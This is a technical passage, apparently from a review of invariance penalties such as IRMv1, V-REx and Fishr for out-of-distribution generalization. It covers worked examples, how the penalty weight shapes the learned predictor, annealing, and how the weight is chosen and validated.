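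Jin and colleagues added random noise to both inputs of the two-bit problem, with a different mean and variance in each training environment. The noise raises the squared error of 0.8x₁ from 0.36 to 0.392 in one environment and 0.379 in the other, and V-REx penalises this difference even though 0.8x₁ is the right predictor. The predictor's covariance with the label, which ICorr compares across environments, stays at 0.64 because the noise is independent of the label. With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1 and V-REx learned to predict zero for every input, whereas ICorr kept using the invariant feature.

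The advantage was smaller on images. With noise in one of the two Colored MNIST training environments, mean accuracy on clean test images was 53.7% for ICorr, 43.2% for V-REx and 36.9% for IRMv1. Even ICorr's accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. Without the noise, all three scored between 67% and 69%.

### The causal predictor in Example 1

The next table applies these conditions to Example 1, where σ² is the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The middle columns give each quantity for the causal predictor, X₁. The last column gives the lowest-risk linear predictor for which the quantity is the same in both environments.

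| Quantity | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | Best predictor that equalises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected label when the output is h (IRM) | h | h | X₁ |
| Risk (V-REx) | 10 | 20 | X₂ |
| Mean gradient (IGA) | (0, −20) | (0, −40) | X₂ |
| Gradient variance for the weight on X₁ (Fishr) | 400 | 1,600 | None |
| Covariance with the label (ICorr, MRI-v1) | 10 | 20 | Constant zero |

Only the IRM condition holds for the causal predictor. V-REx does worse than merely reject it. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ is

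σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²,

and this is the same for both values of σ² only if a = 0 and b = 1. The predictor is then X₂ itself, with a risk of 1 in both environments. A large penalty weight therefore drives V-REx to rely entirely on the spurious feature, even more than ERM does.

The risks differ because the noise in Y changes between environments. If that noise were the same in both, predicting from X₁ would give equal risks however much the variance of X₁ changed. For linear models of this kind, Krueger and colleagues prove that a model with equal risks must have the causal weights, given three distinct interventions on each input. V-REx therefore needs the noise in Y to stay the same across environments, an assumption that Invariant Causal Prediction also makes and that IRM was designed to relax.

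The covariance instead fails because it grows with the variance of X₁. Dividing it by the standard deviations of X₁ and Y would help here, since the resulting correlation is 0.71 in both environments. But unlike the covariance, the correlation is affected by noise in the inputs, which ICorr was meant to avoid.

MRI's full condition also fails to distinguish X₁ from X₂ in this example. It holds for X₁, because the expected value of X₁ given Y is Y/2 in both environments, but it also holds for X₂, whose expected value given Y is Y. MRI-v1 admits neither feature on its own. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* states the assumption that the distributions of the label and of the invariant feature do not change between environments, which Example 1 violates.

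### Matching the features instead

Domain adaptation in its common form matches the distribution of the features across environments, whatever the labels. Some methods train a second network to guess the environment from the features and adjust the features until it fails. CORAL, a simpler method, penalises the squared difference between the covariance matrices of the features,

‖Cov(Φ(X¹)) − Cov(Φ(X²))‖².

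Matching the distribution of features across environments goes wrong when class proportions differ. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 50% in another, and that some feature reveals the illness perfectly. The feature is 1 for 10% of patients in the first hospital and 50% in the second, so it could not keep revealing the illness perfectly if its distribution had to match. More generally, a classifier that labels the same share q of patients as ill in both hospitals has an error rate of at least |q − 0.1| in the first and |q − 0.5| in the second. These add up to at least 40 percentage points, so the average error across the two hospitals is at least 20%, even though a classifier using the original feature would make no errors.

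IRM and V-REx do not penalise the perfect classifier here, because its feature predicts the label in the same way in both hospitals and its risk is zero in both. ICorr does penalise it, as feature matching does, because the covariance between the perfect prediction and the label is 0.09 in the first hospital and 0.25 in the second.

### Total variation and extrapolated gradients

Some recent work keeps the IRMv1 gradient but changes how the penalty combines it across environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) connect the IRMv1 penalty to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. They view the risk as a function of the classifier w, with different environments corresponding to different values of w. The penalty is then the average squared slope, E[|∇R|²], which is the L² form of total variation. They treat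 V-REx as a variant because variance also measures how much a function departs from being constant.

The result requires the features to be uncorrelated with the environment, which is what training is supposed to achieve. It therefore describes a successful solution better than it explains how training reaches one.

Image processing often prefers the L¹ form, which favours functions made of flat pieces. Lai and Wang propose the corresponding penalty, (E[|∇R|])², which averages the absolute slopes before squaring. Slopes of 0 and 0.2 in two environments give a penalty of 0.02 in the L² form and 0.01 in the L¹ form, so the new penalty punishes a single bad environment less. Both penalties are zero only when the slope is zero in every training environment, so neither rules out the false solution of the two-bit problem. In a follow-up, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based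 Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) use a second set of parameters to learn the penalty weight during training.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply the negative weights of Krueger and colleagues to the IRMv1 penalty. Extrapolation requires a quantity that is linear in the data distribution, which a squared average is not. They therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging:

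Jᵉ = E[(∂ℓ(w·Φ(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

One version, v-IRMv1, uses the penalty Σₑ Jᵉ + γ·Var(J¹, …, Jᵐ), where γ sets the strength of the variance term. The other, mm-IRMv1, uses the largest weighted sum of the Jᵉ over all weights that add up to 1 and are no smaller than a chosen minimum, which may be negative.

Because Jᵉ squares each example's derivative before averaging, it equals the squared mean derivative, which is the IRMv1 penalty, plus the variance of the derivative across examples. In Example 1 the causal predictor has a mean derivative of zero, but Jᵉ is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other. Like Fishr, the extrapolated penalties therefore depend on noise as well as on spurious features.

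### Constant error within one distribution

All the penalties so far need at least two environments. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (October 2026) proposed one that needs only one dataset. They assume that Y equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise, and that the noise is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor's expected squared error is then the same whether its prediction is high or low.

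To express this in terms of environments, the method reweights the data according to the prediction g(X), for instance by keeping only the examples with predictions below some threshold. Each reweighting acts as a synthetic environment. The risk of g is the same in all of these environments exactly when its expected squared error is the same at every predicted value, so the method imposes the V-REx condition on them.

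The Cramér–von Mises penalty measures departures from this condition. Writing R for the squared error (Y − g(X))² and R̄ for its average, it is

T(g) = ∫ (E[R·1{g(X) ≤ s}] − R̄·P(g(X) ≤ s))² dP_g(s),

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and P_g is the distribution of the predictions. Imagine sorting the examples by prediction and adding up their squared errors from the lowest prediction to the highest. If the expected error is constant, the first half of the examples accounts for half of the total error on average, the first tenth for a tenth, and so on. The penalty averages the squared deviation from this proportional growth. Yang and colleagues prove that it is zero if and only if the expected squared error is constant across predictions, so it has no gap of the kind that separates IRMv1 from IRM.

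However, a predictor with constant error may not be causal. If the inputs and the label are jointly Gaussian, the residual of ordinary least squares is independent of the inputs, so least squares has zero penalty as well as the lowest risk. This holds in each environment of Example 1 if the noise is Gaussian, so the penalty does not stop least squares from relying mainly on X₂. Yang and colleagues point out the Gaussian case and exclude it by assuming that no predictor with constant error is correlated with the noise in Y.

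The condition also does not suit ordinary classification, because the expected squared error of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which varies with p. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. When several real environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each one and add a separate term for the differences in risk between them.

### The penalties compared

| Method | Quantity held constant | A case that breaks it |
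|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Expected label given the features, tested only by rescaling the output | The two-bit problem |
| L¹ total variation | As for IRMv1 | The two-bit problem |
| CLOvE | Accuracy at each level of confidence, which must equal the confidence | Offsetting errors at 20% and 80% |
| V-REx | Risk | Label noise that differs between environments |
| IGA | Mean gradient | Example 1 |
| Fishr | Variance of the gradient across examples | Example 1 |
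| v-IRMv1 | Mean squared derivative with respect to the output's scale | Example 1 |
| ICorr | Covariance of prediction and label | Class proportions that differ |
| MRI-v1 | Average product of prediction and label | Example 1 |
| Cramér–von Mises | Expected squared error at each predicted value, within one distribution | Jointly Gaussian data |
| CORAL | Covariance matrix of the features | Class proportions that differ |

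## What the penalty weight does to the learned predictor

Many of the results so far assume a penalty weight λ so large that the penalty acts almost like a constraint. Real training uses a finite λ and ends at a compromise between the risk and the penalty. A small example shows this compromise for IRMv1, and why the same λ can be far too weak on one dataset and far too strong on another.

### A two-feature example

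Suppose two uncorrelated features, X₁ and X₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label Y has mean 0 and variance 2. The invariant feature X₁ has a covariance of 0.5 with Y in both training environments. The spurious feature X₂ has a covariance of 0.9 with Y in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

The predictor is aX₁ + bX₂. If the loss is half the squared error, the risk in an environment where the spurious covariance is cₑ is

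Rᵉ = 1 − 0.5a − cₑb + ½(a² + b²).

IRMv1 squares the derivative of this risk with respect to the scale of the output, which is

Dᵉ = a² + b² − 0.5a − cₑb.

The objective is the average risk over the two environments plus λ times the average of (Dᵉ)². Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, the penalty has two parts:

average of (Dᵉ)² = M² + Vb², where M = a² + b² − 0.5a − cb.

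Here c = 0.8 is the mean of the spurious covariance and V = 0.01 is its variance across environments. M is zero when no rescaling of the output would lower the pooled loss, which is already true of the ERM solution. Only the term Vb² treats the spurious feature differently from the invariant one.

Minimising the objective for several values of λ gives the following predictors. The last column shows their risk in a test environment where the spurious covariance is −0.8.

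| λ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.555 | 1.835 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.560 | 1.731 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.244 | 0.728 | 1.119 |
| 1,000 | 0.549 | 0.035 | 0.849 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.506 | 0.004 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Limit of large λ | 0.500 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

At λ = 100, the penalty has cut the spurious weight b by more than two-thirds, but the test risk is still above 1, the risk of a predictor that always outputs zero. The weight a on X₁ rises to about 0.69 before it returns to 0.5. It rises because the output becomes too small on the pooled data as b shrinks, and a larger a compensates.

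For large λ there is a simple formula for the spurious weight. At the minimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to b is zero:

−c + b + 2λM(2b − c) + 2λVb = 0.

The corresponding condition for a is a − 0.5 + 2λM(2a − 0.5) = 0, so λM goes to zero as a approaches 0.5. Since b also goes to zero, only two terms remain, −c and 2λVb, and therefore

b ≈ c/(2λV).

At λ = 1,000 this gives 0.04, close to the exact value of 0.035. At λ = 100 it gives 0.4, which is much too high, because b is not yet small.

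The formula also shows why b never reaches zero. At b = 0, increasing b lowers the risk at a rate of c, whatever λ is, while the slope of the penalty, 2λVb, is zero. A small weight on the spurious feature X₂ therefore always gives a lower penalised risk than no weight.

### Why the right weight differs between datasets

The variance V is the square of half the gap between the two covariances. If the covariances were 0.85 and 0.75 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, V would be a quarter as large, and bringing b down to about 0.04 would take a λ of 4,000 rather than 1,000. In general, the λ needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap ten times smaller requires a λ a hundred times larger. Nobody can calculate V from the data in advance, because it depends on a feature that training has yet to identify.

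The right λ also depends on the units of the label. Suppose a model is trained to predict height with squared error, and the labels change from metres to centimetres. The risk becomes 10,000 times larger and the squared derivative 100 million times larger, so λ has to be 10,000 times smaller to keep the same balance.

Workable penalty weights vary by orders of magnitude. In the regression experiments of *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), a weight of 10⁻⁶ visibly changed training, while at 10⁻⁷ the training error followed that of ERM. For a classification task, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) considered only weights of 10,000 and above, so no single value of λ could serve for both.

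### Removing a feature or only shrinking it

Some other penalties do remove a spurious feature completely at a finite weight. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) explains the difference using Landau theory, which physicists developed to describe abrupt changes such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at a critical temperature. In the analogy, a feature's coefficient corresponds to the magnetisation and the penalty weight to the temperature.

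Their model writes the coefficient of a feature as a product of two weights, β = wθ, as in a network with two layers. It also includes weight decay, an ordinary penalty of ½μ(w² + θ²) that keeps the weights small. Wang and colleagues then consider two kinds of invariance penalty:

- a quadratic penalty, ½λ₂γw²
- a quartic penalty, ½λ₄γ(wθ)²

The number γ measures how much the feature changes between environments. If s is the covariance of the feature with the label and m is its mean square, the size of the learned coefficient is

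|β| = max(0, |s| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Raising λ₂ reduces the coefficient's numerator, which reaches zero at λ₂ = (s²/μ − μ)/γ. Raising λ₄ only increases the denominator, so the coefficient shrinks but never reaches zero. For example, with s = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.133 without an invariance penalty. The quadratic penalty reduces it to zero at a weight of 1.05, but the quartic penalty only reduces it to 0.091 at that weight and to 0.003 at a weight of 100.

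This happens because the terms shrink at different rates near zero. The benefit of using the feature is proportional to wθ, a product of two small numbers. The quadratic penalty is also a product of two small numbers, so it can outweigh the benefit. The quartic penalty is a product of four, so close to zero it is always too small to outweigh the benefit.

The IRMv1 penalty is quartic when the weights are small, because it squares a derivative that is then proportional to wθ. Fishr and the version of CORAL that compares only covariances are also quartic, as is V-REx if a predictor that always outputs zero has the same risk in every environment. IGA and penalties on differences in feature means have a quadratic part. Minimising the worst training risk behaves differently from both groups, and can leave a fixed amount of the spurious feature in the predictor however strongly it emphasises the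 worst environment.

Removing a feature completely helps only if it is the right feature to remove. IGA removes the wrong one in Example 1, and matching feature averages can too when class proportions differ.

### The window of useful weights

With a quadratic penalty, the predictor drops each feature when the penalty weight reaches that feature's threshold. The useful penalty weights lie between the thresholds of the spurious and stable features, where the predictor ignores the spurious feature but still makes some use of the stable one. A stable feature with exactly the same distribution in every environment would have no threshold, but in a finite sample its average always differs slightly between environments by chance.

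Wang and colleagues measured this effect in simulated data with four training environments, using a penalty on feature averages. According to their formula, the spurious feature should disappear at a weight below 1. Given the size of the chance differences, the threshold for the stable feature should be about 56 with 256 examples per environment and about 3,000 with 8,192. As expected, the penalty weakened the stable feature at a lower weight in the smaller sample.

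In simpler tests with one feature, the measured thresholds closely followed the predicted ones, although 24 of the 52 settings had too few usable points to measure a threshold. The distinction between removal and shrinkage also appeared in small neural networks, but at different penalty weights. Training slows near a threshold, so stopping too early there could leave some of the spurious feature in place.

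Wang and colleagues also ran an image experiment similar to Colored MNIST, but with a bright marker in the corner as the spurious feature. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and with 25% label noise the digit's shape can give at most 0.75. The next table shows some of the results. The marker response is the average change in the output when the marker appears, relative to ERM.

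| Digit images in the four environments | Method | λ | Marker response | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | ERM | 0 | 100% | 0.215 |
| Identical | Matching feature averages | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.734 |
| Identical | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.735 |
| Identical | Fishr | 30,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.735 |
| Different but similar | ERM | 0 | 100% | 0.217 |
| Different but similar | V-REx | 1,000 | 8.8% | 0.545 |
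| Different but similar | Fishr | 1,000,000 | 15.0% | 0.552 |
| Different but similar | Fishr | 10,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.543 |

When the digits were identical, V-REx and Fishr did as well as the quadratic penalty, even though they only shrink the spurious feature rather than remove it. A residue of less than 1% is harmless here, so this theoretical difference may matter little in practice. But V-REx and Fishr achieved this with penalty weights that differ by a factor of 1,000.

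When the environments contained different digits, the range of useful penalty weights almost disappeared. Raising Fishr's weight tenfold removed most of the remaining response to the marker, but the network also became worse at recognising digits, and its test AUC did not improve. Each environment had only a quarter as many images here, which may explain part of the decline in digit recognition. IRMv1 lost digit information early even when the digits were identical, but all methods trained with the full penalty from the start, which particularly disadvantages IRMv1.

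A penalty can also destroy a useful combination of features. In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, one feature contained a signal plus a shift that varied between environments, and another contained the same shift with the opposite sign. The shifts cancelled when the features were added, so the sum was stable even though neither feature was. Penalising each feature separately destroyed the sum, while a penalty that accounted for how the features shift together preserved it. The second penalty used the true shifts, which are unknown in real data. None of the standard methods reliably preserved the sum while removing the spurious feature.

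### Collapse to a constant output

The IRMv1 penalty is zero for a predictor that always outputs zero, and a large λ can trap training there. To see how, remove X₂ from the two-feature example, so that only the invariant feature is left. The objective becomes

1 − 0.5a + ½a² + λ(a² − 0.5a)².

The penalty is zero at a = 0 and at the correct value, a = 0.5, but positive in between. At the halfway point, a = 0.25, it is 0.0039, or 3.9 when multiplied by a λ of 1,000. Moving from zero to the correct predictor lowers the risk by only 0.125, so the penalty forms a barrier about thirty times higher than the gain. Gradient descent started near zero stops at a local minimum, a ≈ 0.001. Such a minimum exists whenever λ is above 16.

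Here the constant predictor is only a local minimum, but it can become the best solution available. Suppose chance makes the covariance of X₁ with Y 0.52 in one environment and 0.48 in the other, as could easily happen with a few thousand examples. The predictor with a = 0.5 then has a penalty of 0.0001. Once λ exceeds about 1,250, the weighted penalty is larger than the 0.125 that the predictor saves in risk, so outputting zero gives a lower objective.

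Networks collapse in the same way. In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST results, the most common failure was a network that gave every image the same output. Its accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments, even with further training. When the weight was too low instead, the network behaved as it would under ERM, with a test accuracy of about 10%.

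In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) mapped the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx on a version of the two-bit problem and found that both are low near zero output. A network usually starts training close to that point because its small random weights produce small outputs. This explains why a strong invariance penalty works so badly when applied from the first step.

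### Penalty annealing

The usual remedy is penalty annealing, which means training with little or no penalty for some steps and then raising λ. In the full two-feature example with λ = 1,000, gradient descent with small steps ends in one of two places, depending on where it starts:

| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.001, 0.000) |
| (0.5, 0.8), the ERM solution | (0.549, 0.035) |

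M is zero at the ERM solution and stays close to zero between there and the invariant predictor, so training has no barrier to cross. Annealing therefore lets training approach the invariant predictor from the ERM solution rather than from zero.

Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit on Colored MNIST with nine methods. When they applied the full penalty from the start, every method failed at all five penalty weights they tried. The next table shows test accuracy for the five methods that are also in the earlier comparison of penalties.

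| Method | Random start | After pretraining with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% |

A network trained without colour reached 72.1% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the length of pretraining using test accuracy, so these figures are optimistic. Pretraining for too long could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the best length varied between methods with no clear pattern.

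Krueger and colleagues offer an explanation for this sensitivity. If the penalty rises before the network has learned any predictive features, it pushes the network towards a constant output. Once the network has begun to memorise the training examples, the losses and their gradients become too small for the penalty to have much effect. They suggest raising λ when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to widen, which requires no data from the test environment. The evidence for this rule comes from the same Colored MNIST runs they used to devise it, so the rule needs testing on other tasks.

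Researchers differ on how fast to raise the penalty weight. Krueger and colleagues got their best results from a single jump after about 100 passes through the data, and an exponential schedule did significantly worse. The mechanics experiments also used a jump, from one ten-thousandth of λ to its full value. The independent reproduction on Colored MNIST succeeded with a gradual increase. With all of these schedules, training begins almost as ERM.

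### Dividing the loss by the penalty weight

A sudden rise in λ also makes the gradients much larger, so a learning rate that worked before the jump may be too high after it. In the two-feature example, the maximum curvature of the objective at the ERM solution is 1 when λ = 0 and about 1,800 when λ = 1,000. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by this curvature, so the limit falls from 2 to about 0.001.

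A common solution is to divide the whole loss by λ after the jump, which gives

(1/λ)·Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ) + Σₑ (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)².

Dividing the loss by λ shrinks every term by the same factor, so the minimum stays where it was, but the curvature in the example falls to about 1.8. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by λ, which is how Krueger and colleagues lowered it when λ jumped.

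The Adam optimiser behaves differently because it scales each step by a running record of recent gradients. Just after the penalty weight jumps, that record still reflects training without the penalty. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) therefore clears the record when pretraining ends, which improved IRMv1's results on Colored MNIST.

### Starting from the right answer

Annealing and rescaling help training reach a good solution, but they do not move the minimum. In the two-feature example with λ = 1,000, training that starts at the invariant predictor (0.5, 0) moves to (0.549, 0.035).

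Zhang and colleagues observed such a drift in networks. They began with a network trained on images without colour and applied six methods to the coloured images, each with the largest penalty weight in its search range. Test accuracy fell as the networks started to use colour. The penalties were therefore too weak to keep a network at the correct solution, even though they were too strong for training from a random start. Zhang and colleagues mention that false solutions like the one in the two-bit problem could also be responsible.

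Their own remedy, Bonsai, changes the starting features instead of the penalty. It trains one network normally, then a second that must do well both on the examples the first got right and on those it got wrong, which forces the second to find other features. A third network learns to reproduce the outputs of both. Freezing its features and training only the final layer with IRMv1 gave 69.9% accuracy on Colored MNIST, about one point more than ERM pretraining. On tumour images from several hospitals, test accuracy also varied much more smoothly with λ than after ERM pretraining, when it changed erratically.

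The weights can also change throughout training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* does this for a combination of the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, and it found a better solution than an exhaustive search over fixed weights.

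## How the penalty weight is searched for and validated

The usual way to set a hyperparameter is to train a model with each candidate value, measure each on held-out data and keep the best. For the penalty weight λ, this fails if the held-out data come from the training environments, because spurious features still help prediction there.

In the two-feature example, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 raises the average training risk from 0.555 to 0.872 but lowers the test risk from 1.835 to 0.878. Ranking the candidate weights by their risk on fresh data from the training environments would therefore reverse their order on the test environment and put ERM (λ = 0) first.

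This holds beyond the example. ERM minimises the average training risk by definition, so with enough data and a perfect optimiser, no positive λ can do better on that measure. In practice a positive λ sometimes does better, because the penalty reduces overfitting or because of chance variation between runs, but neither reason has much to do with invariance.

The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST were 87.4% accurate in the training environments with ERM and 70.8% with IRMv1. Selecting the network with the higher training accuracy would have meant choosing ERM, which was only 17.1% accurate in the test environment, over IRMv1, which was 66.9% accurate there.

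*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions a proposal to use the full loss, including the regulariser, as the validation score. This still selects λ = 0, because the penalty is never negative and so the lowest achievable value of the risk plus λ times the penalty cannot fall as λ increases. Scoring models by the penalty alone would select a model with constant output. Giving the penalty the same fixed weight in every model's score avoids both problems, but then somebody has to choose that weight.

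The IRM paper closes with a dialogue in which a student recommends using cross-validation to lower λ when the model is too simple. For example, if Y = X² and X is symmetric around zero, the only invariant linear predictor is zero, so it makes sense to fall back on ERM. Ordinary cross-validation would lower λ in this case, but it would also lower λ on Colored MNIST, where it shouldn't.

### How the original experiments set λ

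The appendix of the IRM paper contains a short program for a version of Example 1. It multiplies the error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty as it is, which amounts to λ = 100,000 from the first step. The paper gives no reason for this number.

For their synthetic study, Arjovsky and colleagues extended Example 1 to ten causes and ten effects of Y. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three environments, where a number e, equal to 0.2, 2 or 5, sets the scale of some of the noise. The paper lists all three as training environments but uses the one with e = 5 to cross-validate λ. The released code trains on the other two and keeps the λ that gives the lowest squared error on the third.

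Whether this selects the causal predictor depends on which noise e controls. For a simplified version with one cause and one effect, the next table gives the mean squared error at e = 5 for the causal predictor and for the ERM predictor trained on e = 0.2 and e = 2.

| Noise that grows with e | Causal predictor | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in Y | 25 | 3.2 |
| Noise in X₂ | 1 | 3.2 |

If e controls the noise in X₂, the spurious feature becomes less reliable at e = 5, and validation correctly favours the causal predictor. If e controls the noise in Y, the spurious feature becomes more useful, and validation favours ERM. The full study included both kinds of problem, and IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants. The range of the search may partly explain this result. In the released code, the weights on the error and the penalty sum to 1, and the error's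 weight is between 0 and 0.1, so λ is never below 9 and the search excludes ERM.

The released code for Colored MNIST sets λ to 1 for the first 190 of 501 training steps and to about 91,257 after that. A later project that reused the code set the second value to 191,257 and left the other settings unchanged. The IRM paper does not explain how the original settings were chosen. The learning rate, 0.00048985…, looks like a draw from a random search. The test environment probably influenced the choice, because the script builds two training environments and one test environment, has no separate validation set, and prints the test accuracy during training.

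*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reused these settings for V-REx, changing only the penalty, and reached 68.7% in the test environment. According to the caption of its Colored MNIST results table, some of the results came from tuning on the test set. The original 66.9% is therefore good evidence that a suitable λ exists for this problem, but not that a user could have found it without labels from the test environment.

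*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, needed many hyperparameter trials and various tricks to exceed 60% test accuracy, and training remained unstable across random seeds. A researcher who runs each value of the penalty weight λ only once can therefore easily mistake a lucky seed for a good weight.

### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and they consider choosing hyperparameters at least as hard a learning problem as fitting the model. They also ask researchers to label results clearly when they used the test environment to help select the model.

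Their software, DomainBed, compares methods under identical conditions. For each method and test environment, it trains models with 20 random hyperparameter settings. For IRM it draws two numbers as follows:

- λ = 10ᵘ, with u uniform between −1 and 5
- number of annealing steps = 10ᵛ, with v uniform between 0 and 4

DomainBed draws λ at random, with a value between 0.1 and 1 as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000. It also draws the learning rate, the batch size and other general settings at random. It splits the data of each environment 80/20, using the larger part for training and final evaluation and the smaller part for model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so that their error bars would include the variation from the random search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

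They then applied three selection rules to the results:

- **Training-domain validation** pools the smaller splits of the training environments and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data have a similar distribution.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains one model per training environment for each setting, each time leaving that environment out and measuring accuracy on it. It picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all the training environments. It assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from one larger population of environments.
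- **Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the smaller split of the test environment. It assumes access to labels that a real user would not normally have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection valid for benchmarking. They limit it to 20 queries, one for each setting, and do not allow early stopping. They suggest adding random noise to each reported accuracy as an alternative, a technique from differential privacy that limits how much repeated queries can reveal.

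The next table gives their Colored MNIST results from July 2020. DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn, and the first two columns average the results. The last two columns cover only the original task, in which colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours |
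|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

With training-domain validation, IRM is no better than ERM. The averages of about 52% combine good results in two test environments with a failure in the third, so they don't show that the networks are guessing. When the environment with reversed colours is in the training data, colour predicts the label correctly for only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. ERM then learns shape without an invariance penalty, and its accuracy in the test environment is above 70%. When the reversed environment is the test environment, colour is useful throughout the training data, so the selected networks rely on it and fail on the test images.

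Leave-one-domain-out does even worse on average because only two environments remain, and each cross-validation model is trained on one and validated on the other. The invariance penalty then has nothing to compare. When one of the two environments has reversed colours, a network that learns the colour rule in either one is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other, while a network that gives every image the same label is right about half the time. Leave-one-domain-out therefore tends to select settings under which the network learns nothing. This probably explains why the selected models had accuracies of only 46% to 50% in these cases.

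Under oracle selection, IRM reaches 65.2% on the original task, so some of its 20 settings produced a network that relied mainly on shape. But ERM also improves, from about 10% to 30%, although it has no penalty weight to tune. The 35-point gap between the methods under oracle selection is therefore a fairer estimate of what the penalty adds than the 55-point gap between IRM with an oracle and ERM without one.

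Using a different penalty does not fix the problem with training-domain validation either. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx in DomainBed with this selection rule, it averaged 52.1% accuracy on Colored MNIST.

High test accuracy can also be misleading. A network that learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggests would be right 90% of the time in the reversed environment, and oracle selection would choose it over any network that uses shape. In their random search, Krueger and colleagues therefore counted a run as satisfactory only if its test accuracy was better than guessing and lower than its training accuracy.

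### How wide to search

A selection rule can only choose among the models it is given, and 20 random settings may not include a good one. Suppose that IRM works only if λ is between 10,000 and 100,000 and the number of annealing steps is between 100 and 1,000. DomainBed's ranges cover six powers of ten for λ and four for the annealing steps, so each random setting has a 1 in 24 chance of meeting both conditions. The probability that at least one of 20 settings does so is

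1 − (23/24)²⁰ ≈ 57%.

Raising this probability to 95% would take 71 settings. In a run of 5,000 steps, another 7.5% of the settings would have no effective penalty, because training would end before the annealing period did.

The search range also matters, because a range that suits one penalty can exclude every weight that works for another. In the marker experiment of Wang, He and Cui (2026), V-REx worked with a weight of 30,000 and Fishr with a weight of 30,000,000, which is far above DomainBed's upper limit of 100,000 for IRM.

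The simulations by Wang, He and Cui also give a reason not to tune λ on a small sample of the data. When the sample was smaller, their penalty on feature averages weakened the stable feature at a lower weight, so such tuning could wrongly rule out a weight that is safe on the full dataset.

### A validation environment with its own shift

Data from the training environments favour too small a λ, so a natural solution is to keep one whole environment for validation. The two-feature example shows how much that environment must differ from the training ones. The penalty still compares the same two training environments, in which the spurious feature has covariances of 0.9 and 0.7 with the label. The candidates for λ are 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and validation selects the one with the lowest risk in a third environment. The last column gives the selected predictor's risk in the test environment,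 where the covariance is −0.8.

| Spurious covariance in the validation environment | Selected λ | Test risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.835 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.731 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 1.119 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.905 |
| −0.1 | 10,000 | 0.878 |

The penalty weight chosen with a validation environment thus suits that environment's degree of shift. A validation covariance of 0.5 is outside the training range, yet the selected predictor still has a higher risk in the test environment than one that always outputs zero, which has a risk of 1. In this example, the spurious feature has to be nearly useless in the validation environment, though that environment does not have to be as extreme as the test environment.

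Even if environments come from one larger population, a handful of them may not include one in which the spurious feature fails. Cross-validation then estimates performance in a typical environment, for which a smaller λ may be better, whereas IRM aims to perform well in the worst case.

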